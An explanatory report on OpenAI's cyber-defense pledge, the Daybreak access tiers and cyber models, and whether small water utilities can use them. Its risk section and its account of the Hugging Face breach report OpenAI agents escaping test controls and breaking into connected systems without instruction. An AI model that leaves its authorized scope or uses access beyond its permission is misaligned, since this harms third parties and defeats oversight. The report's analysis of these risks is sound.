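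OpenAI advises new users to begin with a narrow task and to name in advance who will run it and who will review the results. The town has only one suitable person, so it asks an engineer from a neighboring city to do the review. The technician then asks the model to compare the settings with the list of equipment and identify any controller that an outsider could reach over the internet.

Suppose the model reports three possible weaknesses. The first is in a modem that the town no longer uses, and the firewall already protects against the second. The third is real, because anyone on the internet can reach the controller at one pump station. The town is no safer until someone acts on this finding. The technician goes back to the station, runs the pump by hand, blocks outside connections, sets a new password and saves a backup. The technician and the engineer then check that the controller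 is no longer reachable from the internet and that the pump still works normally. If the station's modem is too old to block outside connections, the town has to buy a new one with its own money.

The technician could have found the same problem without AI by following the federal advice from July to check all outside connections. The model would help the technician read unfamiliar settings faster and might flag something the technician missed. However, most of the hours in this example go into visiting stations, finding records and making the repair. Credits don't cover that work, though hands-on help like the MS-ISAC pilot's could shorten some of it.

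### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI's public pages left several basic terms open as of late November:

- **The split.** OpenAI has not said how much of the $1 billion is credits and how much is training, technical support or partnerships.
- **The size of awards.** There is no published minimum, maximum or typical award, and no statement of whether credits cover all of a recipient's usage or only part. Awards of $1 million would use up the pledge after 1,000 recipients, while awards of $10,000 could go to 100,000.
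- **How OpenAI chooses.** It has not explained how it ranks a water utility against a bank, or a small applicant against a large one. The DropTimes found no detailed criteria for open-source projects either.
- **How long a decision takes.** This matters more than usual in a program with a six-month target.
- **What counts toward the total.** The half-price offer to governments "builds upon" the pledge, in OpenAI's words, but the company has not said whether it counts those discounts as part of the $1 billion. The same goes for work by partners.
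- **What happens after six months.** Governments know that they can have Blue at half the standard price until the end of 2028. Private utilities, cooperatives, banks and nonprofits have no such assurance, and OpenAI has not said whether it would extend the program if defenders had not used all the money by March.

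## What the Daybreak models do and who may use them

OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue, the Daybreak level it promised to every government body it can verify. Blue customers use the same general models as OpenAI's other customers, but some of those models refuse fewer of their security requests. Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically to find flaws and build exploits.

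### From Trusted Access to Blue and Red

Before Daybreak, OpenAI was already vetting security users through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer legitimate security requests. The new model could also help analysts study a program without its source code, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had announced its own security model a week earlier and limited it to a small group, mainly large companies. OpenAI wanted to admit more people. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* quotes the company as saying it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

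When Daybreak launched in May, anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, verified defenders could use it with looser ones, and a small group could try a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorized break-in tests. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor, thought GPT-5.5-Cyber's main advantage was in work with several steps, where a model finds a bug, proposes a patch, runs tests and tries again after a failure. He considered this more important than higher benchmark scores, according to the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026).

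The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June. OpenAI called it "more permissive and more capable" but still offered it only to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Some researchers found that it kept refusing their requests. In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, partly in response to those complaints, and replaced the May arrangement with Blue and Red.

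### Why ordinary safeguards get in the way

OpenAI uses filters outside its general models to screen requests about cybersecurity, and the models themselves decline some requests that get past the filters. Either the filters or the model can block a defender's request that looks like a criminal's. By August, many defenders were getting frequent refusals from several companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

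Blue mainly affects the filters. OpenAI said in August that Blue removed them, but its current help page says that most existing safeguards still apply. Blue is for everyday defense, such as reviewing code, analyzing malicious software, investigating a break-in and checking that a patch works.

Red also reduces the model's own refusals, because OpenAI trained the specialized models to decline less often. One example OpenAI published is a request for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and reads the cookies saved by Chrome, which are small files that can keep a user signed in to a website. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest general model at the time, refused with and without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such a tool could be useful both to a thief and to a tester hired to find out what an intruder could take from a company's laptops.

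### Which models each level offers

OpenAI has released several general models since August but has not updated Blue to match them. The table shows their status in late November, according to OpenAI's help page.

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
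| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | All approved organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Organizations with a further approval |

Blue customers can use Astra, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. When Astra was released in September, it would review code and write patches under those safeguards but would not create an exploit to prove a flaw was real, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI said on 5 November that it was letting more organizations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work through Blue. Later that month, OpenAI was still working on extending the version with looser safeguards to Blue customers generally.

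The newest models on which Blue loosens restrictions, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later, but Blue does not loosen its restrictions. OpenAI is probably being careful because its newer models are better at hacking. The delay should matter little to a town that wants help reading its firewall settings, but a team that needs to prove whether a flaw in its software is dangerous would have to apply for Red.

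### What the completion test measured

For the August release, OpenAI tested how often its models would answer advanced security requests, such as requests to get around a login, gain higher privileges on a computer or combine several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, and GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue and 1.5% without it.

These figures measure how often the models answer requests, not how capable they are. A model that could fulfill a request but declined would score zero on it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported that Sol "succeeded" in 1.5% of requests, which makes Sol sound almost incapable of security work. Axios more accurately wrote that the models "responded".

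The result for Blue increased only from 1.5% to 2.0%, but the test consisted of requests that OpenAI intends for Red. OpenAI's August announcement did not include a test of Blue on ordinary defensive tasks that the filters sometimes block, so it is unclear how many refusals a water utility or a small bank would avoid by getting Blue approval.

### Where the specialized model did worse

OpenAI also tested the models' skills, and GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests but not all. It did better on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can build a working exploit for a known flaw in a controlled setting, and at finding new flaws in open-source software and judging how serious they were.

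Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test in which the models had to find and report flaws in code. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Missing detail could matter a lot to a small organization, where someone who didn't find the flaw has to fix it using the report.

Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test that involves Chrome's V8 component. It leaves more of V8's defenses on than ExploitGym does and gives the models less information about the flaw. Under the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol performed best and used fewer tokens, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens because it reasons at greater length, so recipients could use up their credits faster on it.

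Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, an OpenAI partner, said in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional attempts. In May, he had told CyberScoop that AI "does not fundamentally change the underlying problem", because most organizations still struggle to see how an intruder could move from an initial point of access to their important systems. The two comments are compatible, because a model can save an expert weeks of research without giving an organization a clear view of its own network.

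### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released a stronger specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, which is a version of Astra. OpenAI tested it on the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Both are well defended because developers and security researchers have been inspecting them for years.

Researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). The Linux exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it. GPT-5.6 Sol produced only 166 exploits with the same research setup, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared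 with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

These results come from OpenAI, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave the Firefox findings some outside support by classifying the 81 flaws as high severity. OpenAI says Mozilla began fixing them soon after getting the reports. The results are strong evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws in large bodies of open code, but little evidence of how it would do on a pump controller whose manufacturer keeps the code secret.

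Few of the people the pledge is meant to help are likely to use GPT-6 Cyber themselves. OpenAI offered it first to a select group of Red customers and planned to give the rest access over the following weeks.

### From a flaw to a tested fix

Finding a flaw is only the start of the work. OpenAI describes the rest in its account of the Defense Factory, which it uses on its own software. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, AI agents go through five steps:

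1. Inventory. Agents compare cloud records, settings and lists of owners to work out what systems the company has and which ones outsiders can reach.
2. Discovery. They scan the code, look for ways an attacker could get in, and add any flaws that people or other tools have already reported.
3. Validation. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software. Reading the code is not enough to confirm a flaw. The agents also look for duplicates.
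4. Ownership. They find the team responsible for the affected system and send it the evidence.
5. Repair. They write a patch and test whether it closes the flaw without breaking anything else. After the patch goes live, a further check establishes whether the flaw has really gone.

Agents need human approval before they add an issue to the company's tracking system, and staff handle cases where it is unclear who owns the affected software. The most important decision comes before a tested patch is released, when OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for other organizations, calls for people to review and authorize it. OpenAI started with small batches that people checked, then removed manual steps as the results improved.

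The system grew out of an emergency effort in which more than 250 OpenAI staff checked hundreds of the company's systems. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Early on, the agents gave severity ratings that were too broad and that changed with the wording of their instructions. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, had people check samples, and stopped sending issues to teams until the agents got better at spotting duplicates. In the end, 37% of findings were duplicates.

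Agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings on running software. After this step, the false-alarm rate was 0.81%, and OpenAI had to undo 0.53% of the fixes. These low rates depend on having a copy of the software to test. Without one, an organization would have a much longer list of possible flaws and no quick way to tell which were real. Failure to reproduce a flaw doesn't prove that it is harmless, because the test may not have run properly.

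OpenAI's engineers also knew the software and could correct a bad patch. AI experts told CyberScoop in August that models still need a lot of human guidance and supporting systems. CyberScoop also cited research in which near-frontier models without such guidance sometimes failed to fully fix a flaw or added new bugs.

Other companies have had some success with similar systems. Ramp, a financial technology company, fixed about 100 issues in six days, with agents writing the patches and people reviewing them. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, used agents on 128 collections of code. Both companies write their own software and employ engineers who can change it. In its playbook, OpenAI suggests a six-week start that needs an executive sponsor, a delivery lead, and staff from security and software teams. A town with one technician could follow the steps in order but could not keep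 to the six-week schedule.

The later steps are slower when someone else owns the software. OpenAI reported that AI and expert reviewers had identified 858 issues across 41 open-source projects that it supports. They had produced 263 patches, and the projects' maintainers had accepted 143. Some of the remaining issues may have been false alarms or duplicates, but the difference suggests that finding problems is much faster than getting fixes accepted.

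### How the Chrome flaw went through these steps

Over the summer, GPT-5.6-Cyber found a high-severity flaw in Chrome's V8 that now has a published fix. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-15903 in the public catalogue of known software flaws.

Google develops V8, so ownership was easy to settle. AI did much of the searching, but people chose the target, confirmed the result and decided whom to tell. OpenAI credits the fix to Google and does not say whether a model helped write it.

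In August, OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had also found at least five flaws in a popular phone operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and more than 400 in an operating system kernel. OpenAI was still working with partners and open-source developers to report and fix them.

### Who may use the models

OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations that the user's work is authorized. Buying an OpenAI product does not guarantee approval. Reviewers consider an applicant's identity, its planned use, the risks and its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last factor could favor a large security company over a rural water district, whose work protects only its own customers. OpenAI has not said how much weight reviewers give this factor.

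The account rules are strictest for individuals, who must be at least 18. Besides the physical security key, they need a second secure way to sign in. A passkey stored only in software does not count as the physical key. OpenAI first required individuals to adopt keys by 1 September, but later gave existing users until 1 October, according to its help page. The rule makes sense because a criminal could otherwise use a stolen password to reach the looser model without any vetting. But the same settings turn off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery, so a volunteer who loses the keys and recovery codes may lose the account.

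Organizations follow separate rules. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI checks an organization's security setup and accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. If a security company uses the models for a customer, the safeguards can also include a log of the work.

Users may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have clear permission to test, and they may not go beyond that permission. A bank employee could use it to examine the bank's own website, but not a supplier's server unless the supplier agreed. OpenAI also monitors use. Approval does not include Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. A utility may want to consider this before uploading a map of its network.

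OpenAI also advises customers to run security work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the open internet or to sensitive systems in daily use. It recommends that they test the sandbox regularly, specify which systems the agent may touch, and monitor what the agent does. It encourages Codex users to turn on a mode that checks risky actions before they happen and can block destructive ones. These are mostly recommendations, so a customer could ignore them and give an agent full access to a live network. A utility would also find the advice hard to follow if it has no spare copy of its plant's controls for testing.

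### The risks OpenAI acknowledges

OpenAI said in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misuse means someone using the model to do harm, for example after stealing an approved account or lying about permission. Identity checks and security keys make this harder, but they can't reveal what a genuine employee intends. For that, OpenAI relies on monitoring, which it was still working to improve in August.

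Misalignment means that the model itself acts against what its developers or users want. An agent might leave the system it is supposed to test because a server elsewhere would help it finish the task. Something similar happened in the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's models escaped the controls on a test, then used exposed login details and several flaws to get further into connected systems. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. The company trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay "within the scope that researchers set", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

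Both risks become more serious as the models become more skilled. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking ability High, the second-highest level on its own scale. It gave the highest rating, Critical, to both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI still releases the models, but it restricts who gets the looser versions and monitors how they use them. It argues that giving defenders access is worth the risk because attackers will get similar abilities anyway.

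A model can also make ordinary errors, such as reporting a flaw that isn't there, misjudging how serious a real one is, or writing a patch that doesn't work. OpenAI dealt with such errors in its own systems through repeated tests and human review. A small utility may have nobody to do that review, and a bad change to a pump's controls could do more damage than the flaw it was meant to fix.

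## OpenAI's case for acting within months

OpenAI's argument for the pledge is mostly about timing. AI models around the world are getting better at hacking, including open-weight models that criminals can run themselves. Defenders who can use restricted frontier models have a temporary lead, which OpenAI calls the "defender's window". Many of the organizations that most need those models can't afford them, so OpenAI argues that the companies that own the models should subsidize access immediately, before attackers catch up. Brockman made the argument about timing in *The Defender's Window* in mid-August. OpenAI and its co-signatories added the case for helping organizations with small budgets in their open letter of 27 August.

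### Attack skills are spreading

Brockman's main evidence is the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's agents carried out without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July, according to TechInformed. Brockman sees the breach as a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do within months.

The incident is good evidence that the best models can attack a real company for days without human direction. It is weaker evidence about what criminals could do, because OpenAI was running its own models with reduced safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, estimated that about 700 agents took part. To do the same, a criminal would need a comparable model and enough computing power to run it many times.

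Brockman expects such models to be open-weight, and some open-weight models were already "only a few months behind the frontier" in cyber skills. In the essay, he also warned of a new model due at the end of August, which The Next Web identified from his link as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenAI had gone further in an April action plan, arguing that attackers could do real harm with "even capable mid-tier systems".

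AI also makes attacks quicker to prepare. Hackers used to need a lot of time to learn how the machinery in a power plant or water system worked, which gave operators some protection. Experts have said models greatly reduce this work, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*.

The Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which unlike OpenAI has no AI security product to sell, agrees with the company about the timing. In June, its members, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about new AI models in a joint statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

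This part of the argument holds only if attackers use the new models and can do more with them than they could before. A large rise in simple attacks would support the claim that AI makes attacks more widespread, but not the claim that it makes them more sophisticated. The argument would look weak if AI-assisted attacks stayed rare through the winter, or if attackers kept getting in mainly through factory-set passwords, without help from AI. OpenAI and its co-signatories gave no figures and didn't say when "the coming months" would end, so their forecast has no date by which it can be judged wrong.

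### Defenders are ahead for a short time

OpenAI says defenders have two structural advantages. They can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models while most attackers are limited to open-weight ones.

But that head start doesn't have to shrink. If open-weight models stay the same distance behind, defenders get a new lead each time a better frontier model comes out. They still have only a few months to fix the flaws that today's frontier models can find, because open-weight models will then be able to find them too. This is a more convincing reason to hurry than a general claim that the window is closing.

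Brockman also thinks AI could give defenders a lasting advantage. OpenAI is training models to write far more secure code, and he expects them to help prove mathematically that software is secure, which has been too difficult for people to do at scale. However, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's policy blueprint from October, called the advantage "potentially temporary".

As an example of what defenders can already do, Brockman described asking ChatGPT to check a personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including settings that would have let someone forge emails from Brockman's address. It then fixed them in about an hour. This shows how useful AI can be to someone who doesn't know the right settings. But Brockman used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, so the example is little evidence of the value of restricted models. The site was also simple,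 and Brockman had full control of it. Brockman acknowledged that many of the 13 issues probably weren't exploitable on their own.

The head start matters only if approved defenders have clearly better models than attackers and finish their repairs in time. It would matter much less if an open-weight model matched Daybreak's models within weeks of their release, or if criminals regularly got into approved accounts. OpenAI's April argument about mid-tier models also weakens the case, because if attackers can already do serious harm with weaker models, part of the head start is already gone, and a better model won't help a defender who hasn't fixed the old weaknesses.

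Defenders also need time to learn when to trust an AI agent. Lior Div, chief executive of the security company 7AI, agrees with Brockman about the urgency but thinks trust will determine how fast defenders can move. In 7AI's *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window*, Div wrote that attackers can run agents freely and keep whatever works, while defenders have to answer for every conclusion. Senior analysts at 7AI's customers repeated the agents' investigations step by step before giving the agents more work. Div had expected companies to take years to trust the agents, but it took months. 7AI sells these agents, so Div has reason to be optimistic. Even if it takes only months, a utility starting from nothing could spend much of the window learning to trust its agent.

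### The weakest defenders cannot pay

The US government had recognized this problem before OpenAI made its pledge. According to S&P Global, an executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get AI security tools. The order also set up a central channel for operators to work with the government and AI companies to fix flaws. Separately, the Department of Energy was funding a program run by APPA, an association of local power utilities, to assess its members' office systems and operational technology.

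OpenAI said in August that too many defenders still lacked access to frontier models. Price is one possible reason, and the only one that credits address. A small utility might also fail the vetting or have nobody to apply. If price is the main obstacle, small organizations should start using the models soon after they receive credits. Large amounts of unused credit would suggest that something else was stopping them. If most of the credits went to organizations that would have bought access anyway, the subsidy would not be reaching the defenders who lack access.

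In the open letter, OpenAI and its co-signatories advise organizations to use cheaper models for broad checks and save frontier models for the hardest problems. A town that followed this advice might need only a small amount of credit.

### Why AI companies should pay now

The conclusion that AI companies should pay depends partly on a judgment about who is responsible. OpenAI decides who can use its most capable cyber models, and it can lower their price without waiting for a legislature to approve a grant. No single utility has much reason to pay for the whole search for flaws in a product that hundreds of others use, even though a fix can protect all of them. Delay also makes the help less valuable, because the same credits give defenders a smaller lead once attackers have similar models.

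This reasoning would fail if the money could do much more good spent on staff or equipment, or if access to the models created more risk than it removed. OpenAI doesn't claim that subsidies are enough. In its October blueprint, it asked governments to set security requirements for AI developers and for the organizations that run or use their models. It also listed "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among problems that have persisted for decades.

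### The open letter of 27 August

OpenAI published the letter a day after its full technical report on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI and its co-signatories wrote that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in "the coming months", and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk.

The signatories set out three principles. The first is that existing security practices won't be enough, especially for critical infrastructure, where security teams have long been short of resources. The second is that more defenders should have AI with cyber skills, because it makes specialist work faster and cheaper. The third is that the response should be collective, because AI's cyber skills are advancing worldwide. The signatories think this progress could turn out well, since "no single company should control the future". This is a more favorable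 view of the spread of AI than the one in Brockman's warning about open-weight models.

The letter contains requests to four groups:

- Every organization should treat cyber defense with the urgency of a security incident, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and demand better security in what it buys and builds.
- Security companies and technology partners should make AI defenses practical for critical infrastructure, help operators install them, and work with equipment manufacturers on patches. They should judge progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work.
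- Governments should share information about threats, fund essential services that lack staff or money, and give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI. They should also impose costs on attackers.
- AI companies should provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support. They should also make it possible to trace AI agents and hold them accountable.

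The request to governments came after the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by around a third. Axios pointed out that the signatories themselves made no specific commitments. The letter sets no deadlines and doesn't specify who should provide the money. Some companies also used it to promote their existing products. The password company 1Password, for example, pointed to its products for connecting AI agents to other systems safely.

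### Who signed, and what their support is worth

More than 100 organizations had signed on the first day, and the total soon passed 150. Others could later apply to join, subject to approval. OpenAI's first list included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The financial companies included Citi, Capital One, U.S. Bank, Fifth Third Bank, Visa and Mastercard. The Center for Internet Security also signed.

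Anthropic's signature is notable because the company competes directly with OpenAI. The Irish Times called it OpenAI's "archrival". But Anthropic had already acted on much the same reasoning six weeks before Daybreak, when it launched Project Glasswing. In that program, selected companies use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Three of Daybreak's launch partners were already Glasswing members, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. The two companies' agreement suggests that the warning is more than OpenAI's marketing, though both would gain if more defenders bought AI.

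Security companies also stand to gain from greater demand. Support from the banks and payment companies is stronger evidence in one respect, because they are likely targets and would have to pay for much of the extra security themselves. But they are large, so their support is weak evidence that a community bank could use the help. The Center for Internet Security works with small public bodies every day, but it became OpenAI's partner in the MS-ISAC pilot a week later.

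OpenAI has said the signatories include critical infrastructure organizations, but its first list had no water or power utility. The early signatories all signed before OpenAI announced the $1 billion, so their signatures show support for the warning and the general request for help, but not for the terms of OpenAI's program.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had backed Brockman's argument a week before the letter, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Delangue (2026) thought the real danger was that attackers and defenders had unequal abilities and resources, and he wanted defenders to get help through open models as well as paid services such as OpenAI's. Under his version of the argument, a utility could get that help from an open-weight model without OpenAI's approval.

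### How the pledge answers the letter

OpenAI repeated the letter's warning about the coming months almost word for word in its announcement of 3 September. The pledge covers most of what the signatories asked AI companies to provide.

| Request to AI companies | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Access to models | Subsidized Daybreak access for approved defenders |
| Significant funding | $1 billion, probably mostly in credits |
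| Training and hands-on support | The MS-ISAC pilot and meetings with defenders |
| Shared tools and methods | The Defense Factory design |
| Traceable, accountable AI agents | Nothing in the announcement |

OpenAI made the pledge in response to a request in a letter it had published a week earlier, and it probably planned the two together. But the pledge went further than the letter by including a sum of money and a target date.

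### Altman's meeting with power companies

Altman made the argument to the power industry on 9 September, at the Edison Electric Institute's annual meeting in Colorado Springs. In *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, published in Politico the next day, Mak (2026) reported that Altman offered Daybreak and explained how OpenAI tries to stop people from using its most advanced models against the grid. The agenda also included the effect of data center security on the grid.

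OpenAI's talks with the industry began on 20 July, six days before the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. In July the company also hosted security chiefs from a dozen major utilities at its headquarters. Its larger gathering in the week of the pledge included two large utilities, Dominion Energy and Southern California Edison. Those two companies and the four that Altman met in Colorado did not respond to Politico's requests for comment, so it is unclear whether any of them agreed to use Daybreak.

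John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Politico that utilities differ from big banks because "they cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology". Regulators may limit how much of the cost a power company can pass on to its customers. A small water district, by contrast, may not have the money at all. A subsidy could let a large power company try Daybreak before settling with its regulator how much of the cost it can recover, but the company would have to find a way to pay for it once the credits ran out.

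## The case that small utilities need staff and basic repairs first

Many infrastructure-security specialists share OpenAI's worry about AI-enabled attacks but doubt that small utilities mainly need help finding flaws. They think these utilities lack staff to make repairs, time to shut down equipment, money to replace it, and suppliers who still issue fixes.

Jake Braun helps organize DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference. In August, he told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. He said experts could send the utility alerts and assessments all day, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it".

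Daybreak could add to small utilities' backlog of security fixes. According to Axios, OpenAI says poorer utilities can use the program to review old code, analyze suspicious activity, confirm and rank vulnerabilities, and develop and test patches. Axios's summary does not mention installing a patch in a running plant or replacing a controller. Those jobs need people who understand the physical systems, and Axios said such workers were missing.

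### A five-part federal plan

Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky proposed a five-part federal plan in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (CyberScoop, October 2026). In outline, large utilities would build stronger defenses, smaller ones would get hands-on help, and the federal government would support both.

How much OpenAI's pledge can help a water system depends partly on the system's size. About 450 large and 4,500 medium-size systems serve most of the population, and Kramer and colleagues want them to catch up with industries such as aviation and finance. Another 45,000 or so serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many of these fall below the "cyber poverty line", meaning they lack the money, staff and expertise for effective security, so a better tool alone would do little for them.

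Kramer and colleagues also wrote that about 80% of US water systems lack basic security practices. They took the figure from a senator's press release, so it is a rough guide at best. They are as worried about AI as OpenAI is, and cite the thousands of previously unknown flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found, but they think small systems need people to help them on site.

They called recent government efforts "well intentioned" but said these don't address the underlying causes. One such effort is Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas that the Trump administration launched on 31 August. It gives local water utilities free security services from federal, state and private providers, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In Congress, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam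 Schiff have proposed security standards that vary by type of system, along with $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Divided evenly among the country's 50,000 community water systems, this would be $12,000 a year each, which could buy some equipment but not pay an employee.

After the July attacks, Tatyana Bolton, head of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, urged the government to go beyond bulletins and information-sharing, and asked Congress to fund the grants that help small towns protect themselves. Easterly, the former CISA director, wants part of the grant money to improve manual controls and physical safety mechanisms, so that plants can run safely when their computers fail. ASIS International also quoted her as saying that manufacturers should ship equipment with secure settings, because small-town operators shouldn't have to be security experts to use it.

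Grants would not settle who pays for security in the long run. Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet told Food Manufacturing that outside help could be "parachuted" in, but that utilities would eventually have to pay for security through the rates they charge customers. Utilities often don't set those rates themselves. OpenAI's credits have the same problem as government grants, and a utility that hires someone with temporary funding may have to let that person go when the money runs out.

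### Why repairs take so long in a plant

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a pump controller's software. The utility has to wait for the manufacturer, which controls the code, to write and approve a patch. If the manufacturer no longer supports the device, there will be no patch. The FBI and EPA warned in July that attackers routinely target such devices for that reason.

The agencies advise utilities to replace unsupported devices or isolate them from other systems. They also recommend listing every such device with its owner, location and retirement date, forecasting which devices will lose support over the next 12 months, and reviewing that forecast every quarter. A large city could give this job to its purchasing department, but a two-person utility would have to fit it in between repairing pumps and testing water, and would still need money for the replacements.

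Waiting for a contractor can cause another delay. A controller runs the manufacturer's software and a program written for the particular plant, which determines when a pump starts or a valve closes. The contractor who wrote this program may have the only copy. In *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), WaterISAC told utilities to keep their own copy in a secure place and warned that they might need the contractor's help to follow the federal advice. Many utilities probably called the same contractors that week.

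Some of the work also has to happen at the controller. Many controllers have a switch, sometimes a physical key, that blocks changes to the program when set to "run". The FBI and the EPA recommend leaving it there so that an intruder can't alter the program remotely. To update the controller, somebody has to turn the switch, load the new software and turn the switch back. They also need to check the program before turning it back, or they could lock in changes that an intruder has already made.

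Meanwhile the town still needs water. Staff may be able to run the pump by hand or rely on a full water tower, as Braham did, but they have to plan for this and be there in case something goes wrong. Afterwards they have to check that the flaw is gone and that the equipment behaves as it should. A mistake here can be harder to undo than a bad update to an office's billing software, because a pump that starts at the wrong time can cause a flood.

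In the open-source projects that OpenAI supports, fixes lagged behind the discovery of vulnerabilities even though installing them didn't require stopping a pump. The gap would probably be wider for industrial controllers.

Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, a security company, told SecureWorld that "we are never going to patch fast enough". He would rather divide networks so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest. ColorTokens sells products for doing this, but the federal agencies recommend something similar for old devices. By the same reasoning, AI may be more useful in a water plant for working out how to isolate the equipment nobody can fix than for finding more flaws.

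### Whether AI would have stopped the July attacks

The July attacks allow a rough test of the argument because CISA published the weaknesses it wanted utilities to correct. The table compares what a utility could have achieved with an AI review of its code, with an AI review of its settings, or by disconnecting the controller from the internet without using AI. The ratings are judgments based on how the attacks worked, not experimental results.

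| Weakness | AI review of code | AI review of settings | Disconnecting the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller open to the internet | No help | Could find it, if the utility has the settings | Removes it |
| Factory, weak or missing password | No help | Could often find it | Password stays weak, but outsiders can't reach it |
| No list of computers allowed to connect | No help | Could find the gap and draft a list | Makes the list less urgent |
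| No clean backup | Could help check an old backup for tampering | Could remind staff to make one | No help |
| Modem missing from the utility's records | No help | Little help | Works only after someone finds the modem |

Code review does badly because the attackers didn't need a flaw in the code. They reached controllers over the internet and changed settings as an engineer could, so even a controller with perfect code would have accepted their commands. Iranian hackers had used much the same method earlier in the year, connecting to badly configured controllers with the manufacturers' own programming software, according to the FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

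An AI review of settings would have been more useful. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported that many of the controllers had no firewall or gateway between them and the internet. A model that read the settings would probably have detected this, as would a technician who knew what to look for. AI would have helped most at a utility whose technician couldn't understand the modem's settings and had nobody to ask.

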